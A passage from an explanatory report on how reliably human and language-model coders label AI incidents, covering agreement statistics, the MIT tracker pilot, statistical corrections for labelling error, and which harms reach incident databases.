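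Jiao and colleagues followed a similar process for harm to children and did publish agreement figures. Two team members coded the incidents independently after a pilot round that helped shape the codebook. For the random sample of 150 incidents, the team calculated agreement from the labels the coders chose before any discussion. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the mechanism closest to the harm). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking a plausible worst case, which coders set when the reports did not confirm that the harm had fully occurred.

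If the 150 incidents had the same mix of individual-harm categories as the whole collection, an alpha of 0.73 means that the coders disagreed on roughly 29 of them. Two categories drawn at random from the collection differ about 71% of the time, so the disagreement rate would be (1 − 0.73) × 0.71, or about 19%. The same calculation for failure mode gives about 27%, or 41 incidents. The 95% intervals for alpha would be about 0.64 to 0.82 for harm and 0.58 to 0.76 for failure mode. These overlap too much to establish that people agree better on what the harm was than on what caused it, though that is plausible.

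The coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from rule-breaking (noncompliance), and improper use from malicious use. For instance, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a norm violation, but a coder who thought first of child-protection law could reasonably have chosen noncompliance. Norm violations, noncompliance and malicious use are also the largest categories, together accounting for 853 of the 1,331 incidents.

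Even so, coder disagreement affects the paper's main conclusion less than its ranking of failure modes. Norm violations and noncompliance both belong to the family of deployment failures, which has 779 incidents, and both kinds of misuse belong to another family, which has 297. Moving incidents between norm violations and noncompliance, or between the two kinds of misuse, leaves these totals unchanged, and both are well above the 196 technical failures. But such moves could change the finding that norm violations outnumber noncompliance. Some disagreements must also be between families, as a dispute over the cause of the Kenwood incident would be, and those could change the totals.

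Some of the agreement on harm comes from rules that decide hard cases in advance. When a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the team coded the incident as physical harm because its rule is to code by the reported outcome. Without that rule, one of the coders might well have chosen psychological harm. Some categories still overlap, and exposure to toxic content appears under both psychological harm (62 incidents) and harm to dignity and identity (17). The published alpha covers only the broad categories, so it provides no direct evidence of agreement on finer types such as sexualisation, which has 316 incidents and supports one of the paper's main policy recommendations.

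The low kappa for the worst-case flag may matter most for measuring severity. The coders read the same reports but often disagreed on whether the harm was established. If they can't agree on that, they probably won't agree on how serious the harm was.

Bieringer and colleagues ran a much smaller test, on a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that they first released in December 2024. Two of them coded 16 incidents, which led to changes in the questions. Three of them then coded five incidents with the improved version. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between sets of tags, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the incidents, with a mean of 0.71. If two coders use the same number of tags, an index of 0.71 means that 83% of each coder's tags match the other's.

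The coders disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background in the subject than the third, and Bieringer and colleagues took this as a sign that coders need guidelines. The coders also differed on whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which there is no standard procedure for judging. The mean agreement also covers more descriptive fields, such as the type of model and the sector where it was used, so it probably overstates agreement on harm. Since all three coders helped write the taxonomy, the result shows little about how other people would use it.

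### Severity and regulatory risk

For the pilot that MIT published in June 2026, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the original reports on ten incidents. They used the same criteria and instructions as the language model in MIT's tracker, and they were not allowed to look anything up or draw on what they already knew about an incident. They coded five things:

- the severity of harm in ten categories;
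- the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable;
- the cause, in three parts, including whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the system's life it arose;
- one of seven risk domains, such as discrimination or malicious use;
- one of 24 narrower subdomains.

Quadratic weighted kappa between the reviewers was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. MIT attributes the disagreements to differences in the reviewers' experience, gaps in the reports, and taxonomies that require a good deal of judgement.

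The reviewers could have agreed on most ratings even with a kappa of 0.31, because most incidents involve only a few of the ten harms, so most ratings are at the lowest level. Suppose two reviewers each give 100 ratings, using only levels 1 and 2. If both choose 1 in 83 cases, both choose 2 in four, and they differ in the other 13, they agree on 87% of ratings, yet kappa is 0.31.

The figure is also very uncertain. If the 100 ratings in this example were independent, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.03 to 0.59. The real interval is probably wider, because MIT's 100 severity ratings come from only ten incidents. The 0.56 for EU risk level is based on just ten ratings. The pilot is good evidence that severity needs a clearer codebook, but it gives only a rough estimate of how poorly people agree on it.

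### Eight models and the reviewers' consensus

After coding alone, the two reviewers discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for every rating. MIT then compared eight language models' labels with the consensus labels. Four of the models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. MIT used the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion as the benchmark for the models.

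| What the models coded | Result with the original instructions |
|---|---|
| Cause | Every model was comfortably above the yardstick |
| Domain | Most models were close to it, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | The models that fell short did so by about one incident in ten |
| Severity | Several models were above it, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest ahead |
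| EU risk level | Models did much worse than the reviewers, and four of the eight had a negative kappa |

Gemma 3 27B was among the best models at rating severity, but it was one of the four models that did worse than chance on EU risk level. A team that picks a model for its results on one variable therefore can't assume it will do well on another.

MIT tried to fix the EU ratings by changing the instructions. Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, focusing on the ratings that differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. MIT tested each one separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the yardstick on all five taxonomies. MIT concluded that models can code incidents about as well as expert reviewers, and it plans to recode the whole database with a new model and the revised instructions.

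The pilot does not yet support that conclusion, for three reasons. The first is that MIT revised the instructions and measured the improvement on the same ten incidents. Suppose six versions of a prompt are equally good, and each gets 60% of incidents right in the long run. Each version has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. If their results were independent, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one version scored that high, and that version would look like an improvement. The real chance is lower because all versions were tested on the same incidents, but some of the gain on EU risk level may well be luck or a fit to those ten cases. MIT recognises the problem and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the updated tracker.

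The reviewers' agreement with each other is also too easy a standard for a model scored against their consensus, even apart from the low kappa for severity. Two reviewers might choose the same subdomain for six of ten incidents, then discuss the other four and each persuade the other twice. Each reviewer's original answers would then match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matched it on seven would exceed the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was six, but would score lower than either reviewer against the consensus. That second comparison favors the reviewers, because they wrote the consensus. A fairer one would use a third person who took no part in the discussion, or would compare the model with each reviewer's original answers.

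Finally, "as good as the reviewers" means little for severity, because the reviewers agreed so poorly. If there were again only two levels, and the model and the consensus each put one rating in ten at the higher level, a model with a kappa of 0.40 would exceed the benchmark of 0.31. But more than half of the harms it rated as more serious would have the lower rating in the consensus. Such a model might do as well as a second reviewer, which is a reason to improve the scale before using either to rank harms.

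An earlier check of the tracker supports this. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. A few incidents differed by much more, in some cases because the reports were thin or inconsistent. Differences were more common in categories with verbal criteria, such as discrimination, than in those with numerical ones, such as financial loss. Mylius called the investigation preliminary. The estimate is also a share of incidents, each of which has ten ratings, so if every affected incident had just one wrong rating, only 2% of all ratings would be wrong. That would still be serious if most of the errors were in the small share of ratings above level 1.

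### Why one study reached 0.92

Allmendinger and colleagues report far better agreement. Their main coder, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled all 9,001 incidents in their collection, and on 100 of them it reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 with a human coder. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a fixed 10% of the collection. The researchers ran this comparison between the two models three times and report the range for each label:

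- 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk;
- 0.86 to 0.92 for the provider of the AI system;
- 0.76 to 0.83 for whether the harm fell on an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature;
- 0.73 to 0.80 for whether it arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of it, or in wider social systems;
- 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer.

Most of the gap between 0.92 and MIT's 0.31 exists because the two figures measure different things. MIT's figure is agreement between two people on severity, while the 0.92 is agreement between a model and one person on other variables, since Allmendinger and colleagues did not code severity. Some of these variables are close to matters of fact. For example, an article about a Tesla crash normally names Tesla, so a coder who has read it will rarely choose another provider.

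The type of risk is a better comparison because it uses the same 24 subdomains as MIT's pilot. In the pilot, the models did about as well as the reviewers on this variable or fell short by about one incident, so nothing there suggests that subdomains are nearly as hard for models to code as EU risk levels. Allmendinger and colleagues added more detailed rules for choosing between neighbouring subdomains, which coders apply in a fixed order.

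Under the first rule, an incident counts as malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to do harm. Later rules separate attacks on specific victims from attempts to sway the public. Another rule distinguishes false information that misled someone from a wrong action by a system, such as a classifier's failure. That rule would settle the subdomain of the Kenwood alert, whatever a coder thought of the missed cancellation. Jiao and colleagues instead asked about the failure closest to the harm, and their coders had to distinguish between norms and rules, which is hard to do in real life because the line is blurred.

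Detailed rules do not guarantee agreement, though. The codebook has nine rules on the organisations involved, several of them about deployers. Under these rules, a person who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, nor is a page that only reposts someone else's deepfake, but a journalist who tests a product already on the market is. Agreement on deployers still has the widest range of any label and the lowest single value. To identify a provider, a coder mostly has to find a name in the text, but identifying a deployer means applying a legal concept to an often sketchy account of who used what.

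Requiring an exact quotation for every label also stops coders from filling gaps with general knowledge, which is one reason they can disagree. It helps less when they disagree about what a passage means. In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image unprompted, and the incident was labelled "psychological harm" based on a report that some users found this "disconcerting". Another coder could read the same words and see no harm worth recording.

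The sample may also have made agreement easier. Much of the full collection is malicious use, which is often straightforward to code. For example, a scammer who clones a voice to steal money has clearly committed fraud. MIT chose its ten incidents to cover all seven domains, which gave more weight to the rarer and perhaps more awkward kinds. If the 100 incidents resemble the full collection, they were probably easier to code on average than MIT's ten. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in MIT's pilot, which may explain some of the difference on subdomains but cannot explain the poor agreement between MIT's two human reviewers.

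The 0.92 calls for some caution because it is a single figure "across the labels", and the way an analyst combines labels can change kappa. Suppose two coders answer four yes-or-no questions, each with an even split between "yes" and "no", and match on 90% of answers to each. Kappa is 0.80 for every question. If the analyst puts all the answers into one table with eight categories, chance agreement falls from 50% to 12.5%, because the calculation now assumes that a coder could answer one question with a category from another. Kappa rises to 0.89, although the answers are the same. If Allmendinger and colleagues combined their labels in this way, some of the 0.92 comes from the pooling. Separate figures for each label would avoid the problem.

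Surprisingly, the human coder also agreed with Opus 5.5 better than Sonnet 5.5 did on almost every label. Two models from the same company, working from the same written instructions, might be expected to share more habits than a model and a person. Sonnet may be the weaker coder, but people may also be inclined to accept a plausible label that comes with a supporting quotation. Allmendinger and colleagues say that the human coder worked blind in a separate check on passages from company filings, where kappa was 0.89, but they do not say this about the incident check. If the coder saw the model's labels first, the 0.92 would partly measure how persuasive those labels were.

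The blind check on filings used the same risk types and also gave a high kappa, so a current model can evidently apply a detailed codebook much as a careful person would. But the study provides no evidence on whether the same model could rate severity.

In an older test, Bieringer and colleagues had ChatGPT apply their security taxonomy. Its Jaccard index with the human coders was only about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans, and they advised using language models only to support human annotators. Their open-ended tags are harder to match than a fixed list, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the 0.55 is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

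### A model's agreement with itself

MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it gave the same rating. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models furthest above the yardstick for severity. A model can do well on consistency and badly on agreement with people, or the reverse. A model that rated every harm as negligible would be perfectly consistent, and it would also often match the reviewers on a scale where most ratings are at the lowest level.

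Inconsistency limits how reliable a single run can be, because when a model gives different answers in three runs, at least one of them must differ from the consensus label. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer removes some of the random variation, but not an error that recurs in every run, such as mistaking a lawsuit's claim for a court's finding.

Allmendinger and colleagues' results show why one run is not enough to judge a coding procedure. Kappa for the type of risk hardly changed between runs, but for deployers it was 0.66 in one run and 0.84 in another. If a study had published only one of these runs, readers' impression of the same models and codebook would have depended heavily on which one it was.

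Agreement between two Claude models is stronger evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but weaker than agreement with an independent person. Models from one developer probably share much of their training and may misread the same kinds of article. A team that wants a second machine coder would do better to choose one from another company, and it would still need people to code a sample without seeing either model's answers.

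### Which variables coders agree on

The table lists the published figures by study. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the statistics, samples and categories differ.

| Study | Variable | Coders | Sample | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | All labels together | Model and one person | 100 incidents | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |
| | Type of risk | Two models | 10% of 9,001 incidents | Cohen's kappa | 0.88–0.90 |
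| | Provider | Two models | Same | Cohen's kappa | 0.86–0.92 |
| | Who suffered the harm | Two models | Same | Cohen's kappa | 0.76–0.83 |
| | Where the harm arose | Two models | Same | Cohen's kappa | 0.73–0.80 |
| | Deployer | Two models | Same | Cohen's kappa | 0.66–0.84 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | Two people | 150 incidents | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| | Failure mode | Two people | Same | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
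| | Worst-case flag | Two people | Same | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | All tags together | Three people | 5 incidents | Mean Jaccard index | 0.71 |
| | All tags together | ChatGPT and people | Incidents from the AIID | Jaccard index | About 0.55 |
| MIT | EU risk level | Two people | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa | 0.56 |
| | Severity of harm | Two people | 10 incidents, 100 ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.31 |
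| Mylius | Severity of harm | Model and a person | Spot-checks | Incidents with a rating 1 or 2 points off | About 20% |

Coders agreed most on the type of risk and on who provided the system, although the separate figures for both come from two related models. The human coders agreed more on the category of harm than on its cause, and less still on whether the harm had been confirmed. The lowest value is for severity and comes from the smallest of the studies that used a chance-corrected statistic. This order makes sense because a severity rating depends on earlier judgements about what happened, to whom, and whether the AI system was responsible.

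Since verbal criteria cause more trouble than numerical ones, a team could ask its coders to record only the deaths, injuries, losses and number of people affected, with "not stated" as an option. A program could then assign the severity level by a fixed rule. Coders might still disagree about the facts, but no longer about what "substantial" means. For harms such as discrimination, where a count of victims leaves out most of what matters, the codebook would need worked examples at every level, and new coders would have to test those examples on incidents that were not used to write the codebook.

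## Does agreement between coders mean the codes are right?

On the usual view, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, so a published kappa does not prove that the codes are accurate. Coders who give the same incident different codes cannot all be right, but they can also all agree on a wrong code. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most aimed for high agreement. Several acknowledged that it does not make labels correct, but felt that outsiders would not accept the labels without it.

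When a question has one right answer, disagreement between coders shows error. If one coder calls a record severe and the other does not, one of them is wrong. Two coders who disagree on 10% of records therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%.

That limit applies to individual records but not always to totals. Suppose 34 of 1,700 records, or 2%, involve severe harm, and each coder misses 17 of them and wrongly flags 17 harmless records. Both coders report the correct share, 2%, although half of the records each one flags are harmless. If they err independently, kappa is only about 0.24. An unreliable code can therefore give a correct total when misses and false alarms cancel, but the coders cannot know that they did.

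Agreement between coders depends on whether they make the same errors as well as on how many they make. Suppose two coders catch the same 31 of the 34 severe records and wrongly flag the same 83 others. Their lists of 114 records are identical, so kappa is 1, but nearly three-quarters of the records on them are not severe. If the coders made just as many errors independently of each other, kappa would be 0.23.

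### How coders come to share a mistake

Coders who read the same articles can easily make the same mistake, as with the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School. If a newspaper wrongly calls a video a deepfake because a detection program flagged it, two careful coders will both record malicious use of AI. Requiring them to quote their evidence doesn't help, since both will quote the same sentence. Atherton and McGregor warn the AIID's editors that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated something.

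Language models can also share errors that do not come from the article. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on the same questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. In one dataset, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. Choosing a second machine coder from another company is still sensible, but it does not guarantee independent errors.

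A vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. Exam questions differ from incident records, so these figures don't measure how often models would misread the same article, but they make it unsafe to treat 15 matching labels as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

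Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from several coders' labels without knowing any true answers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes one such method, which requires coders' errors to be independent after accounting for the truth and other recorded facts, such as the length of the text. The method fails when errors share an unrecorded cause, such as a mistake in a wire story that every outlet copied. In the earlier example, two coders each called seven of 100 incidents severe, with two in common. If their errors were independent, about two incidents were truly severe. But the same table of agreement would result if no incidents were severe, mistaken articles misled both coders about the two they share, and their other flags were also false alarms.

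### Definitions that are easy to agree on

Teams can also raise agreement by changing what they measure. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, so the coders could not tell whether to code an exchange once or three times. The team chose to code longer passages to increase agreement. It could then no longer count how often the court heard a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour, although repetition probably affects how people respond to it.

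Something similar could happen with psychological harm in AI incidents. Suppose a broad definition counts any serious distress that a source describes. Two coders each find it in 30 of 100 records, with 22 in common, and kappa is 0.62. The team then narrows the definition to distress that led to medical treatment. Both coders now pick the same five records, and kappa rises to 1. But the count now leaves out at least 17 records in which both coders saw serious distress, and it would probably leave out the student at Kenwood. The narrow code is fine for a study of medical treatment, but it is invalid if the paper still presents the result as the share of incidents with psychological harm.

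*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) shows that two reliable groups of people can measure different things. It compared a language model's ratings of summaries with those of two human panels, whose average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, both good. The model looked strongly validated against one panel, but its ratings were uncorrelated with the other's. The study used a single dataset and does not settle which panel was right. Still, a team that had recruited only one panel could not have detected the disagreement from that panel's reliability. An incident study that checks its model against two coders from its own office has much the same problem.

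### Disagreement that carries information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a sign of error when harms depend on values and experience. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of varied ethnicity, gender and age to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 comments. The participants rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, and the size of the gap differed between demographic groups. Of the 233 comments that mentioned fear, nearly half were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that raters had marked as not harmful. Two coders using only the fixed categories could have agreed on "not harmful" without recording that fear.

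Differences in background also explain some of the variation among CSET's annotators. If a team hires two coders with similar backgrounds to remove this variation, kappa may rise only because the coders share a point of view.

A consensus label hides differences between coders. For *BAIT* (2026), two trained annotators looked for triggers of cognitive bias in 50 news articles. One found triggers of negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. This looks more like a difference in threshold than a series of mistakes. After a discussion, the published count might be 11, 18 or 24, and a reader who saw only that number would not know how much it depended on the annotators' thresholds.

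A coder who overlooks a death in the last paragraph of an incident report has made a mistake rather than offered another perspective. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of problems with labels. The examples here apply them to AI incidents.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A coder overlooks a reported injury | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity | The codebook does not define "major violation" | Clearer instructions |
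| Impossibility | No article mentions whether anyone lost money | More sources, or a "not stated" code |
| Subjectivity | Coders differ on how grave a wrongful arrest is | A more explicit standard, or separate results for each coder |
| Identity | A model answers for the people whom a stereotype targets | Different coders |

Each disagreement lowers kappa by the same amount whatever its cause. To separate the causes, a team can ask coders to code some records again after a few weeks. If a coder's own answers change, the cause is probably carelessness or a vague rule. If two coders each repeat their earlier answers and still disagree, they probably have different standards. This check takes little effort but is rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, which found that only 56 reported it.

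Whether to settle a disagreement depends on the question. The number of deaths has one right answer, and a team should look for it. But there may be no single right answer to whether a chatbot's remark degraded someone, so it is more honest to publish the disagreement. Two coders are still too few to represent the public, and describing how different groups judge a harm requires many coders from each group, as Wang and colleagues had.

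### How 34 severe records become 114

For questions that do have a right answer, the next step is to work out how coding errors affect the results. Suppose again that there are 1,700 records, 34 of which involve severe harm. The coders catch 90% of the severe cases (their *sensitivity*) and correctly code 95% of the others as not severe (their *specificity*).

- Severe records flagged: 0.90 × 34 = about 31
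- Other records flagged: 0.05 × 1,666 = about 83

The coders flag about 114 records, or 6.7%, more than three times the true share. The false alarms outnumber the real cases because there are 49 times as many harmless records as harmful ones. Coding more records in the same way would not correct the error, because the estimate would only settle more precisely on 6.7%.

If the error rates are known, one can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which starts from the two groups of flagged records:

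flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which 34 records are severe.

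The correction depends heavily on the assumed error rates, as the table shows for the same 6.7% of flagged records.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share | Severe records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 2.0% | 34 |
| 80% | 95% | 2.3% | 39 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.8% | 30 |
| 90% | 96% | 3.1% | 53 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 93% | −0.4% | Impossible |

A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the result by a few records, while a one-point error in specificity changes it by about 20. The result is negative, as in the last row, whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also describes this limitation.

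Teams rarely know specificity to within one point. If experts check 200 harmless records and the coders cleared 190 of them, estimated specificity is 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 98%. The corrected share could then be anything from zero to 5.3%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it cleared 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The study therefore sets the corrected share to zero whenever the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. That threshold is based on just three mistakes, but the study's confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in the error rates, and an incident study's intervals should too.

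A coder that misses most cases causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked the work of AI agents caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. When a coder flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share of problems, because a batch with many problems could look the same as one with none.

Coders can label rare harms accurately when the question is close to a matter of fact. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for pregnancies in 5,018,079 police reports on Texas road crashes. A word search narrowed these down to 6,840, and a model confirmed 5,333. People then checked a sample without seeing the model's answers, and from their labels Rafe and Das estimated a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100.0%. They also had the model read about half a million of the reports that the search had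 passed over, to estimate how many cases the search had missed. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577. The word search was essential because without it, a coder that wrongly flagged one report in a thousand would have produced about 5,000 false alarms, nearly as many as there were real cases.

But these codes are accurate only about what officers wrote in their reports. Birth statistics suggest that in any year the reports mention at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected to be in crashes. Rafe and Das therefore use the word "documented" throughout and do not treat their count as a measure of prevalence.

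### Wrong conclusions from model labels

The Rogan-Gladen formula also assumes that error rates are the same for every kind of record. Suppose that 2% of vehicle incidents and 2% of chatbot incidents are severe, and a model catches 90% of both. It correctly labels 95% of the non-severe vehicle incidents but 98% of the non-severe chatbot ones, perhaps because reports of minor crashes use more dramatic language. It will then flag 6.7% of vehicle incidents and 3.8% of chatbot incidents as severe. A paper could report that vehicle incidents are severe almost twice as often, although the whole difference comes from the model's errors. Changing models between two years could create a false trend in the same way.

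Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from 18 language models, using several prompts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant, or reversed its direction.

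The larger models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. For GPT-4o, the 31% is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of tests. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of tests and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%, for a total error rate of 36%.

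These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the 31% should not be applied to current ones. Some of the changes were also small shifts across the threshold for statistical significance. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so their material was probably clearer than many incident reports. In one task, some model labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A newer study, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), found biased model labels on every online forum it examined, though not in conversations with chatbots. Whether the bias distorted the findings depended on where in a conversation the errors fell.

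Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from a model's labels. A high kappa between two people is therefore a poor reason to let a model code the remaining records unchecked. They also found that for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference, so a researcher could easily cheat by choosing that combination. Researchers who use a model to code incidents should name the model and prompt in their protocol and report any others they tried.

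### Using a random sample of expert codes

A team can correct model labels without assuming anything about their error rates if experts code a random sample of the same records. *Prediction-powered inference* compares the two sets of labels in the sample and uses the difference to correct the total. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version, PPI++, which for a share is

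corrected share = expert share in sample + λ × (model share in all records − model share in sample)

where λ (lambda) determines how much weight the model gets.

Suppose a model flags 6.7% of the 1,700 records. Experts code a random 300 and find severe harm in six, or 2%, while the model flags 21 of the same 300, or 7%. The share of flagged records is slightly higher in the sample than in the database, so the share of severe ones may be too. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2% + (6.7% − 7%) = 1.7%.

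Giving the model full weight is a bad choice here because most of its flags are false alarms. With the error rates from the earlier example, the margin of error would be roughly 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the team ignored the model. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the margin as small as possible. Here that is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 1.9% and a margin of about 1.3 points. For a rare harm, a model with many false alarms therefore adds very little to the experts' own sample.

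The model is more useful for choosing which records the experts should read. They could check all 114 flagged records and a random 200 of the 1,586 others. Checking the flagged records would identify the 31 real cases and remove every false alarm. If the experts found no severe harm among the 200, the model could still have missed up to about 24 cases, at 95% confidence. The share of all records that involve severe harm would then be between 1.8% and 3.2%, a narrower range than a random sample of all the records gives for about the same amount of reading.

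*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to comparisons and regressions, for instance of severity across types of system. It gives each record a corrected value. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, state the rule as

corrected value = prediction + (expert code − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

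For records that the experts did not check, the value is the prediction, a statistical forecast of the expert's code based on the model's label and other known facts about the record. Suppose ten similar records each have a prediction of 0.8 for severe harm, none is truly severe, and experts check one in ten. Nine records keep the value 0.8. The checked record gets 0.8 + (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.1 = −7.2. That number makes no sense for a single record, but the ten values add up to zero, which is the correct total. Errors in the forecast don't bias the total, whatever their pattern, provided the team chose the checked records at random with known probabilities and every record had some chance of selection.

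In tests by Baumann and colleagues, these corrections greatly reduced false findings but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than a simple mix of human and model labels did. Using only a random sample of human labels often gave the best protection against false findings, even with just 100 labels.

The experts can also be wrong. Chew and Williams deal with this by having two people code the random sample and an adjudicator decide some of those records. The adjudicator sees a larger share of the disagreements, but any record on which the coders agreed can also be selected. In simulations, the method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated records, as long as the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information. But Chew and Williams define the truth as the label the adjudicator would give, so if the adjudicator reads the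 same mistaken article as everyone else, the method will shift the estimate toward the mistake.

### Standards from outside the articles

Checking for that kind of error requires evidence the coders did not have, ideally court findings, regulators' investigations, company admissions or later corrections. Some of these are stronger evidence than others. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, wrongdoing remains "alleged" after a settlement without an admission, and a company's apology does not establish every claim against it.

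The cleanest test of whether codes are right is to check them against later findings. For example, a team could save the articles from the first week after a robotaxi collision and have two coders use them to record the cause and severity. When the regulator publishes its investigation a year later, the team would compare the codes with its findings. Over enough incidents, this would give estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and show how often the coders had agreed on a wrong answer. The coders must not know the outcome beforehand, which is especially hard to ensure with language models because the investigation may be in their training data.

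Later corrections can also reveal errors that coders shared. A team can compare an old snapshot of the AIID with the live site and look for records whose central facts editors have changed. If both coders agreed on a fact that later reporting overturned, they shared an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, since nobody goes back to most incidents.

Official findings have limits too. A court decides whether someone broke the law, which may not answer a coder's question about which part of a system failed. Investigators also tend to choose serious or disputed incidents, so coders' error rates on those may not apply to a minor chatbot mistake. Companies rarely disclose incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, companies had reported fewer than 2% in their own securities filings. Some facts are impossible to find out. *Lessons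 for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of destroyed device logs.

For harms such as discrimination or distress, a team may have to rely only on indirect checks. Severity codes should generally rise with related facts from other sources, such as compensation payments or time in hospital, but not merely because an article is long or a story was widely covered. In the study with the two panels, the model's ratings of summaries partly followed their length. A team could test for the same fault by checking whether its severity codes rise with the number of words and articles in each record, among incidents with similar known injuries and losses.

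## Which harms reach the databases, and which do not?

Even if every code in a database were correct, the codes would describe only the harms that someone had recorded. Mengesha and colleagues divide the route from a harm to a database entry into six stages:

1. *Detection*: somebody can notice the harm.
2. *Attribution*: somebody recognises that AI played a part in it.
3. *Recording*: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
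4. *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
5. *Capture*: the report gets from there to the database.
6. *Scope*: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

A harm must pass all six stages to reach a database, so the losses at each stage compound. *Reporting bias* arises when some kinds of harm are more likely to get through than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to have the best chance if they clearly involve AI and affect English speakers with the means to complain. As an example of a harm with very little chance, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. These are informed judgements, since nobody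 has measured the chances at each stage.

### Harms that people don't notice or don't connect with AI

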